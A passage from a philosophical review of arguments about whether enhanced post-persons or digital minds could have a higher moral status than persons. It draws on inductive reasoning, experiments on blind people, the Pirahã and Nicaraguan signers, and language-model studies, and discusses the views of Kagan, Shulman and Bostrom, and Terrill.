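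He could instead accept Neiders's conclusion. A new kind of capacity would fit his claim that people cannot describe the criterion, and he could keep his fourth status. But the first step of his argument would then give him little support, because the fact that practical reason can improve forever doesn't show that there are other kinds of capacity to acquire, or that any of them would matter morally.

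Agar's third option is to adopt a scalar view of status, which Mihailov and Dragomir acknowledge some philosophers hold. He wouldn't need induction then, but he would have to give up the equality of human persons that his account of thresholds was meant to preserve.

### Background theory

Mihailov and Dragomir also find the comparison with alien life misleading. They say induction goes from known cases of something to unknown cases of the same thing, as when astronomers reason from intelligent life on one planet to intelligent life on another. Agar's argument isn't induction, in their view, because it goes from two or three types of moral status to a different type that nobody has ever encountered.

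Their rule seems too strict. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted an undiscovered element similar to aluminium, with an atomic weight of about 68. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium four years later, and its atomic weight is just under 70. Mendeleev had inferred an unknown type from known types. Agar could also redescribe his evidence as several cases of one thing, a level of moral status.

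But Mendeleev knew more than 60 elements, and their properties recurred in a regular pattern that left a gap where gallium belonged. Mihailov and Dragomir allow inferences to a new type when the known types are related in a regular way. So their more important objection is that Agar has no such pattern or theory to make up for his small number of cases.

They illustrate the value of theory with an example adapted from the philosopher Samir Okasha. People have knocked small objects such as pencil boxes and piggy banks together countless times, and nothing remarkable has happened. Judging by those cases alone, we would expect the same when scientists smashed subatomic particles together. Scientists expected something different because they had a theory of what the particles were. By contrast, someone who has watched many lobsters turn red in boiling water can expect the next one to do so without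 knowing why. Induction can therefore work with many cases or with a good theory, but Agar has few cases and no agreed theory.

Astronomers are better placed because, although they start from a single inhabited planet, they know that the same physical and chemical laws apply elsewhere. They also have evidence about how common Earth-like planets are and how an atmosphere comes to contain a lot of oxygen. Agar's comparison with singularities has the same weakness. Physicists inferred singularities from general relativity, not by counting other objects. In 1965 Roger Penrose showed that the theory implies that a singularity forms when a star collapses far enough.

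However, Mihailov and Dragomir sometimes ask for too much, as when they give "an account of higher moral status" as an example of the background information that Agar lacks. If he had one, he could simply present it to Buchanan. Astronomers need only a theory of the conditions in which life can arise, not a description of an alien. The equivalent for Agar would be a theory of why sentience and practical reason affect moral status, which people might develop by studying themselves and other animals. If that theory implied that further capacities would raise status, people could infer a higher status without understanding the capacity that confers it. But philosophers don't agree on such a theory even for persons.

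### Counting the steps

Neither Agar nor these critics put numbers on the argument. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much depends on the way we count. Under this rule, if something has happened in s out of n trials and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Here a trial is an increase in mental capacity, and the event is a change in moral status.

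Status changes with both increases, from rocks to sheep and from sheep to persons. The chance that the next increase will change it again is therefore (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 3/4, which fits Agar's description of his argument as moderately strong.

We can also apply the rule to a longer series, roughly in order of mental capacity: rock, bacterium, sponge, jellyfish, worm, insect, toad, lizard, sheep, dog, monkey, chimpanzee, person. This has twelve increases. Agar puts toads and sheep in the same category, so status still changes only twice, once where sentience begins and once at personhood. The rule now gives (2 + 1)/(12 + 2), or 3/14, about 21 per cent. Between the two calculations, we have only divided the same range into smaller steps, without learning anything new about moral status.

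Agar could reply that he doesn't need the very next increase to change status, since a single change anywhere in a limitless range would be enough. On the assumptions behind Laplace's rule, the chance that status won't change in the next m increases is:

(11 × 12 × 13) ÷ ((11 + m)(12 + m)(13 + m))

For another twelve increases, the chance of no change is about 12 per cent, so the chance of at least one change is about 88 per cent. As m grows, the chance of at least one change approaches 100 per cent.

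The rule would give this result even if status had never changed in the first twelve increases. The chance of no change in the next m would then be 13/(13 + m), which also approaches zero. Given enough further trials, the rule predicts that almost anything will eventually happen. It assumes that the chance of a change is the same at every step, and it gives no weight to the possibility that this chance is exactly zero. Buchanan holds that the chance is zero above personhood, so a calculation that excludes this from the start cannot be evidence against him. The same reasoning would wrongly predict a fourth category for the rising number.

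### Counting from the top level

People are also trying to judge how far the scale extends from the highest level they know. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that personhood is the highest status or that there is another above it, with every status up to personhood the same in both cases. If no post-persons exist yet, and people couldn't understand a higher criterion, they would see the same levels either way.

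By Bayes's theorem, the odds after an observation equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under one possibility to its probability under the other. Here both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Similarly, a woman on the third floor who can look down but not up can count three floors, but she can't infer from this whether there is a fourth.

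Agar's own account of the inexpressibility problem leads to this result. He reasons the same way when he denies that people's failure to describe a higher status is evidence that none exists. The argument about alien life faces a similar difficulty. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983 that intelligent observers will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are.

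Moral status might change often or rarely as mental capacity increases, and Agar could compare these two possibilities. If changes were rare, we would be less likely to find two of them below our own level. Finding two is therefore some evidence that changes are frequent, in which case there are probably more above us. This reasoning is sound if status depends on capacity in the same way above personhood as below it. Buchanan doubts that it does, and if Agar is right about the limits of human understanding, we cannot check this directly.

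### Whether better reasoners would see more levels

Agar's hypotheses concern what superior beings would recognise, so it matters how moral judgment tends to change as it improves. Mihailov and Dragomir think history suggests that it becomes more inclusive. They cite the achievements of movements for civil rights and for the rights of women, children and disabled people, as well as growing support for treating chimpanzees as persons. They also mention Peter Singer's idea that practical reason is like an escalator that carries those who use it towards equal consideration for all sentient beings. Post-persons whose moral judgment had improved further might recognise fewer levels of moral status than we do.

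These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Women and enslaved people didn't gain a higher moral status when others recognised their rights, because they had always had the status of persons. The movements corrected mistakes about who counts as a person, which doesn't tell us whether there is a status above personhood. Still, most of these mistakes involved people wrongly claiming to outrank others, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting that enhanced beings would be right to make a similar claim.

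Mihailov and Dragomir note that the argument also assumes moral realism, because it treats moral status as something for superior beings to discover. If moral statuses are conventions, they say, we can decide whether to give enhanced beings a higher one. That may be too reassuring, since the enhanced beings could adopt their own conventions, though nobody would then be discovering a higher status that already existed.

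### How post-persons could treat people

Agar also used induction to predict how large the difference in status would be. Thomas Douglas had suggested to him that it might be small enough to matter only in extreme emergencies. Agar replied that the known differences, between rocks and sheep and between sheep and persons, affect how we may treat each in many ordinary situations. He therefore expected the next difference to be large too.

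Agar was especially concerned about what he called "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing some beings would greatly benefit others. Most people think researchers may not kill one person in an experiment, even to benefit other persons greatly. Agar offered two explanations. Persons may have this protection because they are capable of practical reason, in which case they would keep it after post-persons arrived. Or they may have it because they have the highest status of anyone involved, in which case they would lose it.

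Agar thinks the evidence supports the second explanation. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, so it seems beings of higher status may use those below them. But the first explanation fits these examples just as well, because neither carrots nor monkeys are capable of practical reason.

A better test would involve only monkeys. Suppose vets could save a wild population from an epidemic by killing a few monkeys in a vaccine trial. The monkeys would have the highest status of all the beings whose interests were at stake, so the second explanation implies that the trial would be wrong. Many people would allow it but forbid the same trial on human beings. This suggests that people are protected because they have practical reason, and that they would keep this protection even if post-persons ranked above them.

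Sparrow thought the more important question was what post-persons would actually do. Humans abuse animals far more than any difference in status could justify, so he inferred that post-persons would be unlikely to respect people's rights. This prediction rests on a long record of human behaviour and could be correct even if no status is higher than personhood.

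## 1978 to 2026: experiments on what can be learned without a sense or a vocabulary

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute rely on imagined speakers, such as Locke's blind man, Mary in her black-and-white room, and the sheep with a few hundred words. Psychologists have studied real people who lack a sense, number words or a full language. Their experiments are not about moral status, but they show how much people can say about something they have no first-hand grasp of, and how they learn it.

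### The colour circle

Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, asked people to rank all 36 possible pairs of nine colour names by similarity. They analysed the rankings with multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that places names closer together on a map the more similar people rank them. For people with normal vision, the names formed a ring in the order of the spectrum, with violet next to red, much like Isaac Newton's colour circle.

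Colour-blind participants produced the same ring when they ranked the names, but when they ranked the colours themselves, the ring collapsed along the red-green line. They had learned how red and green are related for other people, even though they could hardly see the difference.

Participants blind from birth did less well. In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, Marmor (1978) describes an early, unpublished version of this research with six blind adults. Their colour names formed a warm cluster and a cool one, with almost no trace of a ring.

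Marmor repeated the task with 48 students. Sixteen had been totally blind since the age of six months or earlier, sixteen had lost their sight later, typically at about 15, and sixteen could see. This time all three groups produced a ring. The early-blind group's ring differed only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

The early-blind students agreed with one another less than the others did. A two-dimensional map accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted students' judgments but only 44 per cent in those of the early-blind students. The early-blind students might also have memorised the order of the rainbow, so Marmor asked how they had made their choices. Five said they had used the spectrum and ten said they hadn't, and both groups' colour judgments formed a ring. The early-blind students remembered learning about colours mainly from chance conversations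 about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice about how to dress for sighted company.

Marmor suggested that the earlier group of six may have been too small to show the full range of blind people's knowledge. Even if the less favourable result is right, people who had never seen colours knew something about how colours are related. This knowledge is part of a functional description, and is the kind of structural information that Nagel hoped to convey to people who lack an experience.

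The task doesn't test first-hand grasp of colour. Marmor expected that if the early-blind students gained sight, they could not point to the colours they had ranked so well.

People seem to learn less obvious associations through language too. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

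### Knowledge from talk and knowledge from inference

A blind woman might know that elephants are grey because somebody told her. She might know that robins have feathers without being told, because she knows that robins are birds. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tried to find out whether such knowledge comes more from being told or from inference.

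They tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults, with another 35 sighted people online for comparison. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. If blind people learn mostly from descriptions, they should agree with sighted people most about whatever is easiest to describe. The researchers therefore also measured how consistently sighted people labelled their piles, using an index that is 1 if everyone used the same word and 0 if no two people did.

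| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting | Consistency of sighted people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Although colour was the easiest feature to describe, it was the one the blind and sighted groups agreed on least. Sighted people consistently put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, but the blind group made no such pile.

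The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they were reasoning from what kind of animal each one was. About 30 per cent said that elephants have fur, and half said that hippos do, which would be a good guess about most land mammals. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, presumably because the other two are birds, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Blind participants sometimes did better by inference than sighted participants did by sight. Just over half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while three quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

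This kind of reasoning works less well for colour, because being a bear doesn't make an animal white. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people learn about appearance mainly by inference rather than by remembering descriptions.

Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) disputed this in a reply. They analysed a large collection of subtitles and argued that sighted people's language contains little information about the typical colours of animals. The consistency index measures how well people can name a colour when asked, but a blind person can only learn from what people actually say, and people rarely mention that a sheep is white. If descriptions of animal colours are rare, the low agreement about colour doesn't show that blind people make little use of the descriptions they hear. Ostarek and colleagues thought that neither source takes precedence.

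More recent work has found a similar mixture of shared knowledge and missing detail. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people described objects in words and in silent gestures. The two groups shared much knowledge and differed most in the details of animals.

### Why stop signs are red

In a later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults about the colours of particular objects and why things have colours at all. The groups often disagreed about particular colours. All the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow, but only half the blind participants did. Most blind people do know that American school buses are yellow, which they could not have worked out for themselves.

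The researchers also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people both thought two lemons were more likely to match than two cars. They also expected two stop signs to match, since a stop sign's colour serves a purpose.

Participants then made the same kinds of judgments about invented objects on an imaginary island. They could not have seen these objects or heard anyone describe them, so they could not answer from memory. The two groups gave very similar answers. They also gave similar explanations for the colours of real things. Some explanations appealed to natural processes and others to what people want, for example by linking white wedding dresses to purity.

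Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, examined these explanations more closely. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects would have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a book of fairy tales, which has a reason to be colourful, and an instruction manual, which does not.

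Both groups gave higher estimates for objects whose makers would want many colours, and the estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how useful many colours would be to each object. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, and a sighted participant's at 0.72. When the researchers asked for reasons, one sighted person mentioned the colourful fairy-tale books at home. A blind person said that such books are usually for children, and that colours grab a child's attention.

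These answers are the closest the colour experiments come to testing whether someone without a capacity can explain why it matters. Blind participants succeeded because they share the purposes that colours serve, such as getting a child's attention or avoiding a car crash. However, nobody asked them why seeing a sunset might be worthwhile for its own sake, which is closer to what Mary's friends thought she was missing.

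People can also know a fact about colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Similarly, a person who could recite why post-persons rank above people might not use that reason when deciding a new case.

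### Seven things without the word "seven"

The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, can see and handle collections of objects as well as anyone, but their language has no exact number words. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported experiments with seven Pirahã adults, not all of whom did every task. In the simplest task, he laid out a row of batteries and asked participants to make a matching row. They did well with up to three objects, but made more errors as the number rose towards ten.

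The errors were typically about 15 per cent of the target number, as researchers expect when people estimate a quantity without counting. If such errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 for a target of two, and people will give exactly two objects about 90 per cent of the time. For a target of four, the standard deviation is 0.6 and the success rate falls to about 60 per cent. For a target of eight, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the success rate is only about 32 per cent.

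Michael Frank and colleagues published another study of the Pirahã in 2008. They first checked the words that Gordon had translated as "one", "two" and "many". When they added spools of thread one at a time, speakers used the word translated as "one" only for a single spool. But when they started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used the same word for as many as six. The word apparently means something like "a few".

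Frank and colleagues then asked 14 adults to match a row of spools with a row of balloons. They did this almost perfectly, even with ten spools. They made mistakes when they had to place their row at right angles to the spools, or when the researchers first hid the spools or dropped them into a can. The researchers concluded that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact quantities when the objects are out of sight or in a different arrangement.

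Someone can match two rows exactly without knowing how many things are in either, by giving each spool one balloon and checking that nothing is left over. The coat exchange tests whether a collection is finite in much the same way. If Frank and colleagues are right, these people can recognise exact equality but have no name for any exact number. A blind student is in roughly the reverse situation, knowing the names of colours but never having seen one.

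Caleb Everett and Keren Madora tested people in another Pirahã village and reported in 2012 that they often made mistakes with quantities above three, even when they only had to match two visible rows. They pointed out that people in the village where Frank's team had worked may have learned invented number words from Madora some years earlier. If that explains the different results, learning a few words had already made people there better at matching quantities.

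A separate 2012 study also suggests that the difficulty comes from lacking a tool rather than from having a different kind of mind. Frank and other colleagues asked English speakers to do similar tasks while repeating speech aloud, which kept them from counting silently. The English speakers made errors much like those of the Pirahã.

The Pirahã have little use for exact numbers in daily life, so their culture could explain some of these results. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues addressed this in 2011 by studying four homesigners in Nicaragua, deaf adults who had never had access to a spoken or signed language and communicated with their own gestures. They had jobs, used money and lived among people who counted.

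The researchers showed four homesigners stories in which a number mattered and asked them to retell the stories to people they knew. The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things there were. They were reliable up to three but often only approximately right for larger numbers. They also made mistakes when matching collections of more than three objects. Four people are a small sample, but their performance suggests that living among people who count isn't enough to learn exact numbers above three if nobody can teach you a counting sequence.

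These number tasks test whether people can name an exact quantity and reproduce it. No one had shown that exact numbers were beyond the Pirahã or the homesigners in principle. Children who cannot yet count usually learn within a few years.

### Understanding that somebody is mistaken

Understanding other people's beliefs is much closer to holding someone to account than understanding colours or numbers is. If a man takes somebody else's coat, whether we should blame him depends partly on whether he thought it was his.

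Psychologists test this understanding with stories about false beliefs. In a typical one, a boy puts a toy under the bed and leaves the room, and somebody moves it to a box. The psychologist asks the child where the boy will look for the toy when he comes back. Three-year-olds usually say he will look in the box, where the toy really is. By about age five, most children correctly say he will look under the bed.

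Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied the ability to understand false beliefs in users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children began to create after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first children developed a fairly simple language, and younger children who joined later made it richer. In 2009 Pyers and Senghas reported that the older signers, by then adults, used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. They also did poorly on a picture version of the false-belief test that required very little language. The younger signers used more signs for mental states and did better on the test.

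Pyers and Senghas retested people about two years later. Those whose vocabulary for mental states had grown had also improved at understanding false beliefs. They were already adults with years of social experience when they failed the earlier test, so youth does not explain their failure.

Of all the participants, these adults most resembled the talking sheep before they improved. They had a language and could describe what people did, but they apparently struggled to see why somebody would search in the wrong place. They later overcame this limit by learning from other people, without needing a new kind of mind.

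Homesigners provide a stricter test of whether social experience is enough to develop an understanding of false beliefs. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* found that, without linguistic input, deaf adult homesigners did not develop this understanding from watching other people interact. They could still work out what another person could see. Homesigners are sociable and show none of the social difficulties associated with autism, so a general social impairment is unlikely to explain the result.

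*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies of deaf children whose hearing parents did not sign. These children were late to understand false beliefs even on tasks designed to use as little language as possible. This result answers the objection that language might only help people understand the test, and not the beliefs it covers. The children's vocabulary and their grasp of sentences such as "he thinks that the toy is in the box" both predicted how well they did.

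Other findings make the role of language less certain. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants looked longer when an actor searched in a place that did not fit her false belief, which suggested that some understanding of belief comes before speech. Later attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results.

The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing people on more advanced tests, such as recognising a double bluff. A small group who had signed from birth did no better than the other deaf participants, although they should have had an advantage if language were the whole explanation. But the reviewers suspect that the results partly reflect the format, because participants probably had to read the questions.

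### Speakers with no senses

A person born blind can still touch a statue or feel the heat of a fire. A language model that learns only from text has no senses, so researchers can use it to find out how much information about the senses text contains.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to judge how similar two sensations were in pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste or timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute). The models' answers correlated significantly with human judgments in all six. They also reproduced the colour circle and the pitch spiral, on which notes an octave apart lie close together.

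The researchers treated these results as a lower limit on how much people could learn about perception from language. Some of the resemblance may have a simpler explanation, because when the models received a colour as a hexadecimal code, they could have estimated similarity partly from the digits, which give the amounts of red, green and blue.

In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how language models and people rated about 4,400 words. The two agreed most on features that don't depend directly on the senses or movement, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. They agreed less on sensory features and least on features of movement, such as how much people use their hands or feet to interact with something. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual features. An earlier version of this research, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023),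 suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts.

In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), models rated how strongly people experience things through each sense, and the larger models' ratings mostly followed human patterns. But GPT-4o rated hearing, touch and sensations inside the body higher than people did. GPT-4o can also process images and sound, so its successes don't show what can be learned from text alone.

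Text alone may not be enough to learn even abstract ideas, which nobody can see or touch. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, this time with 21 models. It finds a large and consistent difference in how models and people connect abstract words to experience. People often explain such words by mentioning feelings, bodily states and social situations. The paper also finds patterns inside one family of models that correspond to such experiences, even though the models' lists differ from people's. A different list is not necessarily a worse explanation, but the result makes it less safe to assume that the full meaning of moral words can be learned from text alone.

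Language models also show that a fluent first-person description proves little. Hauptman and colleagues gave their colour task to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates resembled those of blind and sighted people, though less closely than the two human groups resembled each other. When they asked why it had given an instruction manual so few colours, its answer began "Most I've seen". The model had never seen anything, but the phrase is common in the human writing it learned from.

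### Missing a sense and missing a way of reasoning

Like Mary, the blind participants lacked a sense, and they used reasoning to make up for it. Mere persons would lack a post-person's way of reasoning, so the participants' success in describing colour doesn't show that mere persons could describe a post-person's practical reasoning in the same way.

The participants could also learn from people who had the sense or vocabulary they lacked. Blind people learn about colour from a language that sighted people created, and language models learn from text by people with working senses. The older Nicaraguan signers could learn new signs from younger ones, and even the Pirahã could learn number words from visitors. There are no post-persons to talk to, so people who try to describe a higher moral status have no such help. A closer comparison would be a community in which everyone had always been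 blind. Its scientists might discover light with instruments, but they would have no reason to invent words for the colours sighted people see.

These experiments also provide no example of cognitive closure. The Nicaraguan signers came to understand false beliefs, and children learn to count. People born blind may never have a first-hand grasp of colour, but only because of damage to their eyes or the nerves behind them. An experiment on Agar's thesis would need speakers who could talk and learn well but permanently lacked some form of reasoning. Three-year-olds who fail false-belief tests are a partial match because they can already talk, but they soon become able to pass.

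Such speakers may be hard to find, and the talking sheep may be impossible, because learning a language may bring some of the missing reasoning with it. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) raises the possibility that language is a key ingredient of human-like intelligence and not just a product of it.

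## 2019 to 2026: describing higher moral claims in familiar terms

Several recent authors describe beings whose moral claims would be stronger than ours because they would have more of something we already value, such as autonomy or happiness. These accounts don't require any new capacity. If one of them works, people can explain at least one way a being could have a higher moral status than theirs, even though there are no post-persons to learn from.

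### Kagan's hierarchy

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan argued against "unitarianism", the view that every being with moral standing has the same moral status. Unitarians hold that equal pains count equally, whether a person or a mouse feels them. DeGrazia's Interests Model is a view of this kind. Kagan thinks animals count for less than people, though far more than people usually admit, and he calls their present treatment a moral horror. He summarised his main argument in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. It has two premises:

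1. The features that give beings moral standing come in degrees.
2. Beings with more of these features count for more, unless something special prevents it.

It follows that persons rank above dogs, and that dogs probably rank above fish. It also follows that "superior beings", who have much more of these features than people do, would rank above people unless something special prevented it. Kagan finds this possibility humbling but not unacceptable.

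Buchanan had asked what a threshold above personhood would be like. Kagan's argument shifts the burden of proof to anyone who thinks status stops rising at personhood. Buchanan's explanation for why it stops was that having the capacity for accountability matters, but having more of it does not. The second premise of Kagan's argument is also only a presumption, and it gives no reason why greater autonomy should make the same headache matter more. Van der Deijl co-wrote a review essay on Kagan's book that addresses whether the moral badness of pain depends on who feels it and rejects two of Kagan's central premises.

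Kagan's argument seems to imply that cleverer people have a higher status than others. He replies that differences between ordinary adults are tiny compared with the difference between a fly and a person, so we can probably ignore them. For readers who want full equality, he suggests that status rises in steps, with everyone on the same step having equal status. He doubts that status could stay level only across the exact range of normal human ability, since nothing seems special about that range. He thinks it more likely that there are several steps, one for people and others for broad groups of animals.

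Agar's weak thresholds also divide moral status into steps, but Kagan proposes a mechanism that would produce them. Under what he calls "practical realism", we judge moral rules by how well they would work for agents with our actual knowledge and motivation. People applying a rule with twenty levels of status would often put animals on the wrong level, so Kagan expects about half a dozen levels at most, with perhaps a few more if we ever meet superior beings. People would usually assign a level by species and make exceptions for obvious cases, such as Kagan's example of a golden retriever that takes a "supervitamin", starts writing poetry and discusses its plans for next summer.

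Practical realism makes understanding less important for using a rule. People can rank dogs above fish without studying either animal's mind, and they could follow a rule that ranked post-persons above people if they could recognise a post-person. They would still need a reason to adopt the rule. Practical realism also seems to imply, though Kagan does not draw this conclusion, that the best rules for post-persons might differ from the best rules for us, because post-persons with better judgment could manage more levels of status than we can. In that case, whether any status is higher than personhood would depend partly on who was applying the rules.

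### Having more at stake and counting for more

Shulman and Bostrom discuss machine minds with conscious experiences and desires in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), a draft of a chapter that came out in 2021. They start from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose, and replace this term with two others. A "super-beneficiary" is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a "super-patient" has a superhuman moral status.

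They give nine ways in which digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, including these:

- **Cost of living.** The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. It would then buy 120 months of life instead of one.
- **Speed.** A mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.
- **Pleasure.** A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have produced pains more intense than any pleasure, and engineers could design minds without this imbalance.
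- **Easy preferences.** A mind that wanted only that there should be at least fourteen stars would already have what it wanted.

Most of these descriptions are easy to understand. Derek Parfit thought it was hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human lives, but imagining millions of lives doesn't pose that difficulty.

Stronger preferences are harder to describe than they seem. Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose someone assigns 0 to having no drink, 1 to tea and 3 to coffee. She is indifferent between tea and a one-in-three chance of coffee, because 3 × 1/3 = 1. Multiplying all her numbers by ten changes none of her choices, including those between gambles. We therefore cannot conclude from the numbers alone that one being wants something ten times as much as another does.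 Shulman and Bostrom note that such comparisons need some further way to put different minds on a common scale.

How to share the world would be a serious question even if digital minds and people had equal moral status. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, people should give them everything, even if humanity perished. They prefer a compromise. If people kept 0.01 per cent of all resources, the outcome would be almost as good by utilitarian standards, and people could still be very rich because digital minds would create so much wealth.

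A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates outweighing people by number with outweighing them individually. One of the nine paths the paper describes is that digital minds could copy themselves quickly and outnumber us. A million copies might together have a stronger claim than one person, but so might a million human beings, so the strength of their combined claim does not show whether any single copy ranks above a person.

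Super-patients are closer to what Buchanan wanted someone to describe. Shulman and Bostrom define them as beings whose interests deserve more consideration than a human being's even when those interests are no stronger. This definition covers what a higher status would do for a being, but not what would qualify a being for it. They report Kagan's view that the relevant capacities could reach superhuman levels, acknowledge that others disagree, and say that they will mainly discuss super-beneficiaries. They add that it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the most efficient at producing moral status, which is a reason to suspect that super-patients are possible but not a description of one.

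In *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a collection they edited with Hazem Zohny, Clarke and Savulescu consider why philosophers talk about moral status at all when they could talk about interests and obligations. One answer is that the idea of moral status connects what we owe a being with the capacities it has. The definition of a super-patient covers only what we would owe it and leaves out its capacities. So the paper describes super-beneficiaries in detail but mostly just names super-patients.

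### Whether the same interest can count twice

Chan (2019) asked whether, when two beings have identical interests, we have a stronger obligation to satisfy those of the being with higher moral status. She raised this in *Chimeras, Superchimps and Post-persons*, a conference talk on which she based a chapter of the same collection. She left the question open but pointed out that a suitable case is hard to find. To say that a mouse and a human have the same interest in staying alive, we would need a way to measure that interest. We would also have to separate each one's interest in living from its interest in everything it would do with its life.

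The difficulty affects Kagan's theory too. Suppose a superior being's capacities give it ten times as much to lose by dying as a person has, and also double its status. Its life would then count twenty times as much as a person's. In a comment on an online forum, Nicolas Delon calls this kind of reasoning "double-counting". A being's capacity for welfare already affects how much it can gain or lose, so it shouldn't also determine how much each gain or loss counts.

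The objection is weaker if status depends on a feature other than the capacity for welfare, such as autonomy. Kagan could then say that the being's capacity for welfare makes its loss larger, while its autonomy makes a loss of any given size more important. He would still have to explain why autonomy makes a pain such as toothache more important, since toothache hurts a poor reasoner as much as a good one.

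### Whether respect requires a higher threshold

Buchanan, whose view is roughly DeGrazia's Respect Model, doubted that anything could rank above a person. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that supporters of the model are in fact committed to placing post-persons above us. In outline:

1. Beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities have full moral status, and beings with only rudimentary ones have partial moral status.
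2. If post-persons exist, they have sophisticated capacities.
3. If they do, the capacities of mere persons are only rudimentary.
4. So if post-persons exist, they have full moral status and mere persons have partial moral status.

For the sake of argument, Terrill accepts Buchanan's claim that nothing can rank above full moral status. Post-persons would therefore have full moral status, and people would lose it.

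The third step is doubtful. If "sophisticated" means able to reason practically and answer for one's actions, people will still have sophisticated capacities after post-persons arrive. They will still be able to make and keep promises, for example. If the word means "more advanced than those of other beings", then full status has always depended on which other beings exist, and supporters of the Respect Model have no reason to accept that.

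Terrill also defines post-persons as radically enhanced persons with a higher moral status than ours. He thinks this definition prevents Buchanan's assumption that all persons are equal from getting "off the ground". But Buchanan can accept the definition and deny that any radically enhanced person would meet it. Terrill acknowledges in a note that his argument might seem to assume its conclusion, and replies that he is describing what the model requires in principle. He has shown that the model's supporters should respect a higher status if there is one, which Buchanan never denied.

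Terrill compares treating post-persons as our equals to treating a brilliant mathematician as if she didn't know basic arithmetic, which would be insulting. In "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), however, Stephen Darwall distinguished esteeming someone for her abilities or character from giving proper weight to the fact that she is a person. The mathematician deserves more esteem than most people for her mathematics, but she has no stronger claim to a hospital bed. The comparison supports greater esteem for post-persons without showing that they have a higher moral status.

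Terrill deliberately gives no full account of what post-persons would be like, and he mentions Agar's inexpressibility problem in explaining why. He suggests that fiction could help. In Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", aliens called heptapods experience time differently from humans, and their language reflects this. Readers can follow the description, but the story gives them no reason to think that experiencing time this way would give someone a stronger right to life.

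In a passage Terrill quotes from her chapter, Chan suggests that a higher status might not involve a stronger right to life. Persons have a higher status than kittens, but not a stronger claim not to feel pain. A higher status might also give post-persons some further protection without changing ours. People have a right to an explanation when others coerce them, and sheep lose nothing as a result. If someone could say what the further protection was, it might meet Buchanan's demand for a new form of treatment.

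### Less vulnerable and lower in status

Gray (2020) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, arguing that radically enhanced people would rank below us in moral status because they would be harder to harm.

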